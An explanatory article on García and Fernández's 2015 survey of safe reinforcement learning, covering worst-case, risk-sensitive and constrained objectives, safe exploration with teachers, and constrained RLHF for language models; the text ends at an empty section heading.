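# García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning

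## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what did the 2015 survey set out to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being shown the right answer. After each action, it receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts what it does next time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do serious damage, such as wrecking an aircraft or bankrupting a company. In August 2015, García and Fernández, two researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, brought together the scattered work on such tasks in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The survey defined safe reinforcement learning as a subfield and sorted its methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores.

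### A helicopter learning to hover

One of the survey's recurring examples is a robot helicopter that has to hover in one place. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues (2003) fitted a model of a helicopter's dynamics and used it to learn hovering and several manoeuvres used in a competition for radio-controlled helicopters.

In the simulated version García and Fernández used, the *state* is a list of twelve numbers giving the helicopter's position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. The *action* is a list of four control settings. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, which in this task is a penalty. It is close to zero when the helicopter is on its target point, more negative as the helicopter drifts away, and far more negative if it crashes. A flight lasts 6,000 steps unless a crash ends it early. Straying more than 20 metres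 from the target or tilting more than 30 degrees from the target orientation counts as a crash. Because of wind, the same action in the same state does not always lead to the same next state.

The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of such a task. What the agent learns is a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking it. Researchers score a policy by its *return*, the sum of the rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

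$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

In this formula $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the future fades. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Because of the wind, the same policy earns a different return on every flight, and the usual goal is the highest *expected return*, the average over all the flights the policy could produce. (García and Fernández use "return" for both the sum and its average, which can trip up a reader of their formulas.)

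Many methods work towards that goal through *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method of this type, starts from rough estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$. The term in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value estimated from $r$ and $s'$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the update closes.

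The accuracy of Q-values depends on the agent's experience. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never discover that another one is better, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest method is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value.

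### Two ways to crash

Suppose that training is over and we can choose between two policies (the numbers are invented). The first holds the helicopter tightly on target and scores −10 on 99 flights out of 100, but on the hundredth a gust makes it crash, for −1,000. Its average is −19.9. The second hovers loosely, never crashes, and scores −30 every time. The first policy has the higher expected return, and more training will not help, because the agent has found what its designers asked for. A crash penalty above 2,010 would reverse the ranking, but somebody has to choose that figure, and the rarer the crash, the larger it has to be.

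A different problem arises before there is any good policy to choose. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 makes about 600 random moves in a full helicopter flight. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) warned that such a strategy may crash a helicopter constantly. A learner that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid this by reasoning, because it has to enter a dangerous state before it can mark that state as dangerous. Practice in a simulator makes the crashes harmless, but García and Fernández point out in the survey that heavy optimisation in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, and what the agent has learned there often fails on the real machine.

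An experiment in García and Fernández's 2012 paper shows that total reward is a poor measure of crashes during learning. Over 5,000 simulated flights, averaged over ten runs, an evolutionary method had the highest total (−7.13 × 10⁷). This method mutates and recombines a population of neural-network controllers, and it had won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. García and Fernández's own method, which makes small random changes to the actions of a controller that already flies safely, had a similar total (−7.57 × 10⁷) and crashed far less often. On a more cautious setting it never crashed, but its total fell to −18.01 × 10⁷. The evolutionary method crashed only early in learning, so anyone who tested only the finished controller would have missed the crashes.

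Solving one of these problems may leave the other unsolved, and researchers still have to stress the difference. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) object that most theoretical guarantees for tasks with safety constraints hold only after learning has converged or only on average, which they argue is not enough when a single violation can cause damage.

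### The survey and its definition

García and Fernández had worked on safe exploration before writing the survey. Their 2012 paper tested their method on four tasks: hovering, parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and running a virtual company, where failure meant bankruptcy. They submitted the survey to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2013 and revised it in November 2014. The journal published the 44-page survey in August 2015. They said the field had no established taxonomy, and they wanted to supply one and give newcomers a place to start.

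García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return on tasks that also demand reasonable performance and/or obedience to safety limits, while the agent is learning and/or once it is in use.

Each "and/or" broadens the definition. Reasonable performance can matter even where no state is off limits. For example, an investment policy that does well on average but occasionally loses a fortune breaks no rule, yet few people would want it. A safety constraint is a limit that the agent must respect however good the reward beyond it, such as a boundary around the helicopter's target. The definition covers a method that wrecks a hundred helicopters during training but ends with a policy that never crashes, as well as a method that protects the helicopter throughout training. Safety can concern performance, constraints or both, and can apply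 during learning, deployment or both, so the wording allows nine combinations.

This breadth fits the literature García and Fernández reviewed, where, as they note, risk had taken many forms and often was not physical. It also makes it hard to use the definition to rule anything out, because "reasonable" has no threshold. The clause about maximising the expected return fits poorly with a good part of the survey, since several of the methods it covers rank policies by something else. Later definitions can be narrower. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, introduces the subject as reward maximisation under hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements.

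### The classification

In 2012, García and Fernández sorted the field into three trends: work on the return and its variance, work on *error states* (states that count as failures, such as a crashed helicopter), and work that uses teachers. In the 2015 survey, they instead grouped methods by what they change. One family changes the *optimality criterion* (also called the optimization criterion), which is the quantity used to rank policies. The other keeps the criterion and changes exploration.

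- **Change the optimality criterion**
  - *Worst-case criterion:* prefer the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.
  - *Risk-sensitive criterion:* trade expected return against risk, with a parameter that sets how much risk matters.
  - *Constrained criterion:* look for the best expected return among policies that stay within set limits.
  - *Other criteria:* rank policies by measures borrowed from finance, or by the whole spread of returns.
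- **Change the exploration process**
  - *External knowledge*
    - *Initial knowledge:* start the learner from examples or an existing controller instead of from nothing.
    - *Demonstrations:* derive a policy from recorded examples of the task.
    - *Teacher advice:* let a person or a program guide the learner while it learns.
  - *Risk-directed exploration:* choose exploratory actions with the help of a learned measure of risk.

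The survey's two families of methods differ roughly in whether they aim for safety after learning or during it. García and Fernández observe that most work on optimization criteria aims to produce a safe final policy, with little concern for safety during learning. Constrained methods are a partial exception because they limit exploration to what the constraints allow. Safety during learning is mainly the aim of methods that change how the agent explores.

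The new scheme also grouped some methods differently. In 2008, Alexander Hans and colleagues proposed treating any step with a reward below a set threshold as fatal. The 2012 classification placed their method alongside the work on error states. The survey places it under teacher advice because a separate, cautious policy acts as the teacher.

### What the survey covered

García and Fernández tabulated most of the methods they discussed by type of learner, size of the state and action spaces, form of risk, and exploration strategy. The table has 30 entries, 10 on criteria and 20 on exploration. In the counts below, "large" includes continuous spaces, such as the positions and control settings of a helicopter.

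| Branch | Entries | Model-free | Small states and actions | Large states, small actions | Both large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case criterion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-sensitive criterion | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Constrained criterion | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial knowledge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher advice | 11 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Risk-directed exploration | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
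| **All** | **30** | **21** | **12** | **9** | **9** |

The table leaves out some methods, and has no entries for the "other criteria", so its counts cover only a selection of the field. Even so, they clearly lean away from the criteria, since teacher advice alone has more entries than all the criteria together.

Of the 30 entries, 21 are *model-free* methods, which learn from experienced rewards without first working out how the environment behaves. Six are model-based, meaning the agent estimates how the environment responds to its actions and plans with that estimate. Two search directly over policies, and one describes states by objects and their relations. García and Fernández thought models deserved more work, because an agent with a good model can foresee the result of an action before taking it. But building the model also takes exploration, and an agent that explores aggressively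 to make its model accurate can run into the catastrophe that the model should help it avoid.

Twelve entries in the table had been used only on problems with few enough states and actions to list. The last column covers problems where both the state and action spaces are large, such as hovering, and eight of its nine entries come from the exploration family. The ideas for ranking policies by risk were older and more mathematically developed, but only one of them appears in that column.

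The risk column is the least consistent, with 17 different labels for 30 methods. The labels include variance, error states, unknown states, fatal transitions and "human", which means that a person decides what looks dangerous. García and Fernández concluded that a common benchmark is hard to devise because methods with different safety objectives produce different safe policies. There was often no shared measure to support a claim that one method was safer than another.

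Of the 30 methods, 14 deliberately include randomness in the choice of action: five use ε-greedy exploration, six use softmax (the better an action's estimate, the more often the agent picks it), and three add random noise to a continuous action. Nine others are purely greedy and always take the action that currently looks best. In some of the 14 methods with a random element, a teacher or a constraint limits the harm. Others aim for a safe policy at the end of learning, not for avoiding damage along the way.

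The survey describes the field before deep learning reached it. In December 2013, the month García and Fernández submitted the survey, Mnih and colleagues (2013) presented a neural network that learned to play video games from raw pixels, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes this as a major step because the network needed no features designed by hand. Even after its revision in November 2014, the survey cited no papers on deep reinforcement learning. It does discuss neural networks, most prominently as helicopter controllers tuned by evolutionary methods. García and Fernández wrote that building safe exploration into the learning of such controllers is almost impossible, because it is so hard to tell from a network's weights what the agent already knows.

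## How can a different objective make an agent safer?

Ranking the two invented helicopter policies by their worst flight instead of their average reverses their order, because the loose policy scores a steady −30 while the tight policy's crash scores −1,000. The methods in the first half of García and Fernández's classification all likewise replace the quantity that the agent maximises. It is hard to find a quantity that matches the danger the designer has in mind and that an algorithm can still optimise.

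### Preparing for the worst

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can be a treacherous guide and proposed ranking policies by their worst outcome:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \min_{w \in \Omega^{\pi}} E_{\pi,w}(R)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of available policies and $\Omega^{\pi}$ is the set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that policy $\pi$ can produce. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ, so the usual criterion picks the first. But the first policy's worst-case return is 44 + 2γ, which is 266 less than the second's worst case of 310 + 2γ.

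Heger also adapted Q-learning to this criterion:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

There is no step size here and no averaging. An estimate can only fall, so it has to start high, and a single bad transition lowers it for good, however rare that transition is. In 2003 Gaskett tried the method on a grid with a cliff and random transitions, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett's alternative blends the best and worst next actions:

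$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\big((1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

(The survey's printed version omits the final $-Q(s,a)$, which the update needs to converge.) With β = 0, the update is ordinary Q-learning. At β = 0.5, Gaskett found it as pessimistic as Heger's method, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. It may be this pessimistic because it guards against the agent's own worst next action rather than bad luck, and so treats any square from which the agent *could* step off the cliff as dangerous.

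Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged the worst-case criterion too restrictive for most purposes. García and Fernández agree, because the criterion gives full weight to disasters that may never happen. Heger had already proposed a milder version that ignores outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold.

So far the agent's only trouble is bad luck in an environment whose probabilities are fixed. It may also be wrong about the probabilities themselves, for instance because it estimated them from too few flights. A *robust MDP* handles this with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments:

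$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_{\pi,P}(R)$$

This objective averages over chance outcomes and takes the minimum over environments. The difference matters because experience can reduce an agent's uncertainty about its environment but not the randomness within it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example. From a start state, one action always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent does not know which action is which. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, and with γ = 0.9 it earns about 2.4. A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers where the chosen action led earns about 4.3.

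Robust MDPs are hard to solve in general. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *rectangularity*, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Under this assumption, the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. An algorithm can then find the worst probabilities for each state separately, even if one unknown, such as the helicopter's weight, actually determines them all. This makes the problem tractable but adds some pessimism.

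### Trading return against risk

Risk-sensitive criteria let the designer choose how much pessimism to apply. The one that García and Fernández describe as the most popular and best analysed, from Howard and Matheson in 1972, passes the return through an exponential function:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_\pi\big(e^{\beta R}\big) = E_\pi(R) + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R) + O(\beta^2)$$

A negative β penalises variance. Suppose β = −0.1 and the agent must choose between a certain return of 10 and a gamble with an equal chance of returning 0 or 22. The gamble has a higher mean, 11, but a variance of 121. Under the exact criterion, the gamble is worth about 5.9, while the first two terms of the expansion give 11 − 6.05 = 4.95. Both values are below 10, so the agent takes the certain return. They differ because the two-term expansion leaves out later terms, which are significant for a gamble this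 large.

The survey is inconsistent about the sign of β. In Definition 5, a positive β means risk aversion, but in the discussion of the exponential formula it means the opposite. Definition 5 fits a different formula, expected return *minus* β times risk.

The exponential criterion is also a worst-case criterion. García and Fernández cite two proofs of this from 2012, and Grand-Clément gives the formula. An adversary distorts the probabilities to minimize the expected return plus a penalty for the distortion, and the criterion's value equals that minimum. In the gamble above, the adversary cuts the chance of winning 22 from a half to about a tenth. The average falls to 2.2, the penalty adds 3.7, and the total is again 5.9.

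García and Fernández objected to this criterion mainly on practical grounds, because the best policy under it can change with time and it does not fit easily into model-free methods such as Q-learning. Borkar had already derived a Q-learning variant for it in 2001, and the objection has weakened since. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, list further model-free algorithms and add one of their own.

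A more direct approach subtracts risk from return:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \big(E_\pi(R) - \beta\,\omega\big)$$

If $\omega$ is the variance, this is the rule Markowitz proposed in 1952 for choosing investments. García and Fernández note that variance penalises unusually high returns as much as unusually low ones and can understate the risk of rare disasters. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also showed in 2011 that optimising this trade-off in an MDP is NP-hard in general. Mihatsch and Neuneier worked with temporal-difference errors instead, giving more weight to transitions that turn out worse than average.

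### When low variance hides danger

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk as the probability $\rho^\pi(s)$ that policy $\pi$, starting from state $s$, ends in an error state. They objected to any measure of risk based on the return. If a chemical plant's return is its yield, they argued, it seems wrong to include the harm from an explosion in the same number, especially when lives are at stake.

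Their first test was a six-by-six grid with 11 error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and another was in the far corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction, and reaching a goal gave a reward of 1. Every policy in this grid has the same worst case, so comparing worst cases can't show which policy is safer. Comparing variance doesn't help either, because a policy that heads straight into the error states gets zero almost every time, and its returns vary no more than those of a policy that heads straight for the goals.

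Geibel and Wysotzki set a risk limit of 0.13. Their algorithm maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the expected return and $\rho$ is the risk. It starts at $\xi = 0$, which yields the policy with the least risk, and raises $\xi$ until a state is about to exceed the limit. The policy with the least risk had an average value of 0.442. Ignoring risk raised the average only to 0.46 and put two more squares over the limit. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two that kept every ordinary square within the limit.

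Their second task, controlling the outflow of a tank upstream of a distillation column, illustrates the point about variance more clearly. The reward depended only on how close the outflow stayed to 0.8, so a controller that always chose 0.8 had a perfect return with no variance, whether or not the tank overflowed. Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm found that controller at every risk setting. With a 10% chance of violation allowed, Geibel and Wysotzki's controller, which could react to the tank's level, had a squared deviation of 0.020, against 0.048 for an earlier analytical method that followed a fixed schedule. When they made their own controller follow a fixed schedule, its squared deviation was 0.062, so much of the gain came from reacting to the level.

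García and Fernández object that the agent has to visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate $\rho$, which is a serious fault if each visit destroys a helicopter. They also object that methods of this type distort the values of actions and so lose their true long-term worth. This second objection fits Mihatsch and Neuneier's method better than Geibel and Wysotzki's, because Geibel and Wysotzki's agent stores separate estimates of return and risk and combines them only to choose an action.

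### Measuring the bad tail

The survey's remaining criteria come mostly from finance. *Value-at-risk* is a cut-off, such as the return that a policy falls below no more than 5% of the time. For the tight helicopter policy that cut-off is −10, which doesn't reflect crashes at all because they make up only 1% of flights. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average return in the worst 5% of cases, which is −208 for the tight policy and −30 for the loose one.

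The *Sharpe ratio* is the expected return divided by its standard deviation. In a portfolio experiment by Castro and colleagues in 2012, using it as the objective produced a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset. García and Fernández took this as a reason to avoid the ratio.

García and Fernández were more interested in Morimura and colleagues' attempt to learn the whole distribution of returns, from which a designer could compute any of these measures, but the only demonstration had 14 states. *Distributional* reinforcement learning has since applied the idea using neural networks. Optimising the tail of the distribution remains harder than estimating it. Wang and Cao's *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for finite problems, but guarantees only that it converges to a locally optimal policy under certain conditions.

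### Setting a limit and finding its price

Geibel and Wysotzki's risk limit already points to the third family. Instead of guessing how large a crash penalty should be, the designer states how much danger is acceptable and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. In a *constrained MDP* the agent receives one or more cost signals beside the reward, and the problem becomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\ E_\pi(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi(C_i) \le d_i \ \text{ for each } i$$

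where $C_i$ is the discounted sum of cost $i$ and $d_i$ is its limit.

García and Fernández also describe a broader family of constraints, in which the limit can apply to almost anything. One constraint sets a minimum expected return, which suits a designer who already has a decent policy and does not want to end up with a worse one. A *chance constraint* requires the expected return to reach a minimum with high probability, given the designer's uncertainty about the environment. Castro and colleagues capped the variance of the return. Moldovan and Abbeel required that the agent be able, with a chosen probability, to get back to where it started. This rules out crashing a helicopter, for example, because it could not then return. The most practical example is a tax-collection system that Abe and colleagues deployed at New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance, with legal, business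 and resource constraints.

The usual solution is the *Lagrangian* method, which maximises reward minus cost multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose one policy has reward 10 and cost 4, another has reward 6 and cost 0, and the limit on average cost is 1. The first policy exceeds the limit, and the second leaves it unused. The best plan is to choose between them at random before each run, using the first a quarter of the time. The average cost is then 1 and the average reward is 7.

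The price that supports this mix is λ = 1, at which both policies score 6. An algorithm can find it by trial:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(E_\pi(C) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Below a price of 1 the agent prefers the first policy, the cost exceeds the limit and the price rises. Above 1 it prefers the second and the price falls. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain, a mixture may be necessary to meet the limits exactly. But the mix satisfies its limit only on average. One run in four still costs 4.

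With neural networks, the main worry is that a single update may push the policy far over the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) addresses this by keeping each new policy close to the old one, calculating an upper bound on how much the expected cost could change, and taking only steps for which the bound stays within the limit. The added complexity has not always helped in practice. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) note in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat more sophisticated ones in earlier benchmarks.

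Some worst-case methods now use Lagrange multipliers too. Designers often protect a neural network against small errors in its inputs by adding a robustness term with a fixed weight to its training objective. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this weight is a Lagrange multiplier that is never updated. They instead set a minimum for worst-case performance and update the multiplier to meet it.

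### From average limits to limits on every run

García and Fernández objected to constrained methods because the threshold is hard to choose, the methods do not prevent fatal events in the short term, and they tie risk to the return or its variance. Using separate cost signals largely answers the last objection, but the first two still apply to limits on average cost. Lin and colleagues observe that such limits spread the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory, whereas a car has to keep its distance from other cars at every moment.

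Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a stricter constraint in simulation. In their CarGoal task, a car drives to a goal past hazards and accumulates a cost in each episode, with a benchmark limit of 25. They compared the usual constraint on average cost with one on the average *excess* over the limit, under which a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one. They also let the agent see how much of the limit it had used. Each figure below comes from five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

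| Constraint | Trained for | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost | one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | a range of budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost | a range of budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The agents trained on average cost obeyed their constraint but still went over 25 in about a third of episodes, often by a factor of two. The stricter constraint nearly eliminated these violations in agents trained for one budget, but reduced their return by 18%. Training over a range of budgets sacrificed far less return but left more violations. It also makes it easier to choose a threshold, because the designer can change the limit after training. All these figures describe finished policies, so they don't measure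 how often the car behaved unsafely while learning.

An even stricter limit applies at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a limit on the torque of a robot's joints, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. They note that such limits are hard to learn and that designers often enforce them with an external filter that blocks unsafe actions.

Lin and colleagues build the requirement to stay safe into the objective using the exponential criterion. Each safe state has some probability that the system will still be safe one step later. The product of these probabilities along a path, averaged over paths that stay safe, is the probability of staying safe for the whole run. A step with a 50% chance of disaster halves the product, however safe the other steps are. Because a product of probabilities is the exponential of a sum of their logarithms, the exponential criterion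 can directly maximise the probability of staying safe over the long run.

### Helpfulness under a harm limit

Constrained methods have also reached language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes that a single score may be inadequate when helpfulness and harmlessness compete. In 2023 Dai and colleagues split the two in a method called Safe RLHF. They fit a reward model to judgements of which answer is more helpful and a cost model to judgements of which is more harmful, then solve:

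$$\max_\theta\ E[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for harm, and it rises and falls during training, as in the two-policy example. The method has the same weakness, since a model can keep its average harm score under the limit while some answers score well above it. The limit also works only as well as the cost model recognises harm.

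Later work changes parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, much like the survey's chance constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of one that changes. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) identifies the memory and computing needed to train three models as a drawback. Another successor, SafeDPO, turns the problem into supervised learning. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original design as a test case, applying the original design's reward and cost models to a small language model with 70 million parameters.

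Changing the objective suits language models better than helicopters. During training, a language model's harmful answers usually go only to the cost model, so it matters little how many it produces before it learns to stop. A helicopter that learns by flying can crash before a better objective has taught it not to.

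## How can an agent explore without doing damage?

García and Fernández argue that an agent's protection has to come from outside, because on its own the agent can recognise a dangerous state only after entering it. Many dangerous states are traps, which the agent cannot leave.

### Why curiosity is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result about *asymptotically optimal* agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it is then in. This is a weak requirement, because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no other policy would do better there.

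They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. If the agent gives up some course of action for good, its experience so far fits both the real environment and one in which another try would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that has to succeed in every computable environment cannot ignore that possibility, so it must keep trying everything. If each try of something dangerous has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

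The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

The theorem does not give a time for the agent's destruction, and it does not apply to agents with more modest aims. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that weighs possible environments by their probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59 (on a scale where a steady reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5). After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will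 never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a better reward, but it also avoids any other consequences of trying again.

They also designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Given enough time, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but it must avoid disaster.

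### What a teacher's examples leave out

The simplest way to use a teacher is to give the learner a good start. In the evolutionary helicopter method, Martín H. and de Lope put copies of error-free controllers into the first population and allowed only small changes to them. García and Fernández describe a general weakness of this approach. Exploration after the start can take the agent into states it has no information about, which fits the method's early crashes. A further problem with reusing knowledge from an earlier task is that the agent may not have been able to learn that task safely either.

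Demonstrations can replace exploration altogether. In a 2010 study of helicopter aerobatics by Abbeel and colleagues, a teacher flew the manoeuvres and a program fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings. Reinforcement learning then used the model to find a policy, so the real helicopter wasn't at risk until the policy was tested on it. A policy learned this way can outperform the teacher, but the quality of the demonstrations limits what the agent can learn, and they don't show what to do in states the teacher never reached.

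In an experiment from their 2012 paper, García and Fernández stored all 600,000 state-action pairs from 100 helicopter flights by a safe controller. A program then flew the helicopter by copying the action from the nearest stored state, and it crashed repeatedly. The nearest state never matches the current one exactly, so each copied action is slightly wrong. The errors add up and carry the helicopter farther from the recorded states, which makes the copied actions fit even less well.

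### A learner that asks for help

Teacher advice can cover these gaps, because the teacher remains available while the agent learns. Either the learner or the teacher has to recognise when the learner needs help.

In a method Clouse proposed in 1997, the learner asks for help when the highest and lowest Q-values in a state are close together, which the method treats as a sign of uncertainty. This fails in mazes, where a wrong turn usually adds only a couple of steps. Suppose the exit is ten steps away and gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. The right move is worth 0.914, and a move that the agent has to undo is worth 0.895. These values are correct, yet a fully trained agent could keep asking for help, because the small gap reflects how much the choice matters rather than how much the agent knows.

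García and Fernández's own method, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), asks for help when the agent is far from anything it has experienced. It keeps a store of *cases*, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimated value, and works as follows:

1. **Copy the teacher.** The store starts empty. At each step, the program finds the stored state nearest to the current one. If the distance is within a threshold θ, the agent takes the stored action. Otherwise, the teacher acts and the program stores the new case.
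2. **Estimate values.** The agent follows the copied policy, and the program averages the returns that follow each stored state.
3. **Explore near known cases.** In a known state, the agent adds random noise to the stored action. In an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent is back among known states.
4. **Keep what works.** The program learns only from episodes whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far. From these it adds the teacher's new cases, and it replaces a stored action with the noisy version if the temporal-difference error was positive, meaning that the result was better than predicted.

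The threshold θ is the average distance between one state and the next when the teacher is in control. If the store grows too large, the program discards the cases it uses least. With a store capped at 49,735 cases, the program could copy the controller without crashing the helicopter, though the copy scored slightly worse than the original (−85,130 per flight against −78,036).

The amount of noise, σ, determines how much risk the agent takes. In the parking task, the teacher took a long route around an obstacle. With σ at 0.0009, the car never hit anything in 500 trials but improved only slightly. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned the highest total reward of any method tested, but it collided 78.8 times on average, or in almost one trial in six.

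The other tasks, including hovering, showed a similar trade-off. In pole balancing, the high-noise runs of 12,000 trials included 243 failures, just over half of them in the first 4,000 trials, before the learner had moved its known states towards the centre and away from failure. In the business simulation, the agent competed against five programmed companies by setting ten variables, such as prices and advertising. The teacher averaged a profit of €5.24 million per episode and the copy €4.02 million. Medium noise caused no bankruptcies, while high noise caused a few but brought the highest total reward of any method.

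PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, which is only roughly right. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the car's steering after the copying stage, the car kept hitting the wall even without exploration noise. The method also needs a reasonable starting policy. When a helicopter learner started from a policy that crashed on nearly every flight, it improved a little and then got stuck.

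The agent has full control until it crosses the threshold, and by the time the teacher takes over, a crash may be unavoidable. In PR-SRL, a 2013 successor, García and colleagues replaced the threshold with an S-shaped curve. The probability that the teacher acts rises gradually with distance, so the teacher can begin to help before the agent leaves known territory.

### Teachers who step in

Other methods leave the timing to the teacher. In a 2013 method by Vidal and colleagues, a person watches a robot and presses a joystick button to punish a mistake. The person then moves the robot to a better position and presses a second button to let it continue. Thomaz and Breazeal's agent pauses for 1.5 seconds at each step so that a person can send advice, but such pauses would be impractical for a helicopter in flight.

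García and Fernández object that these methods have no rule for when to intervene. The same person may help in one situation but not in a very similar one, or may change their mind about what is risky while the agent is still learning. Constant supervision also takes time and money.

Rosenstein and Barto let both sides contribute to every action:

$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

Here $a_T$ is the teacher's action and $a_E$ is the agent's action with some exploratory noise added. The agent has full control when $k = 1$, and the teacher does when $k = 0$. Either side can set $k$, so the formula covers both an agent that asks for help and a teacher that steps in. It suits continuous actions such as steering, but the average of two safe actions is not always safe. If the agent steers left around a tree and the teacher steers right, weighting them equally can send the vehicle straight into the tree.

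### Learning which actions are risky

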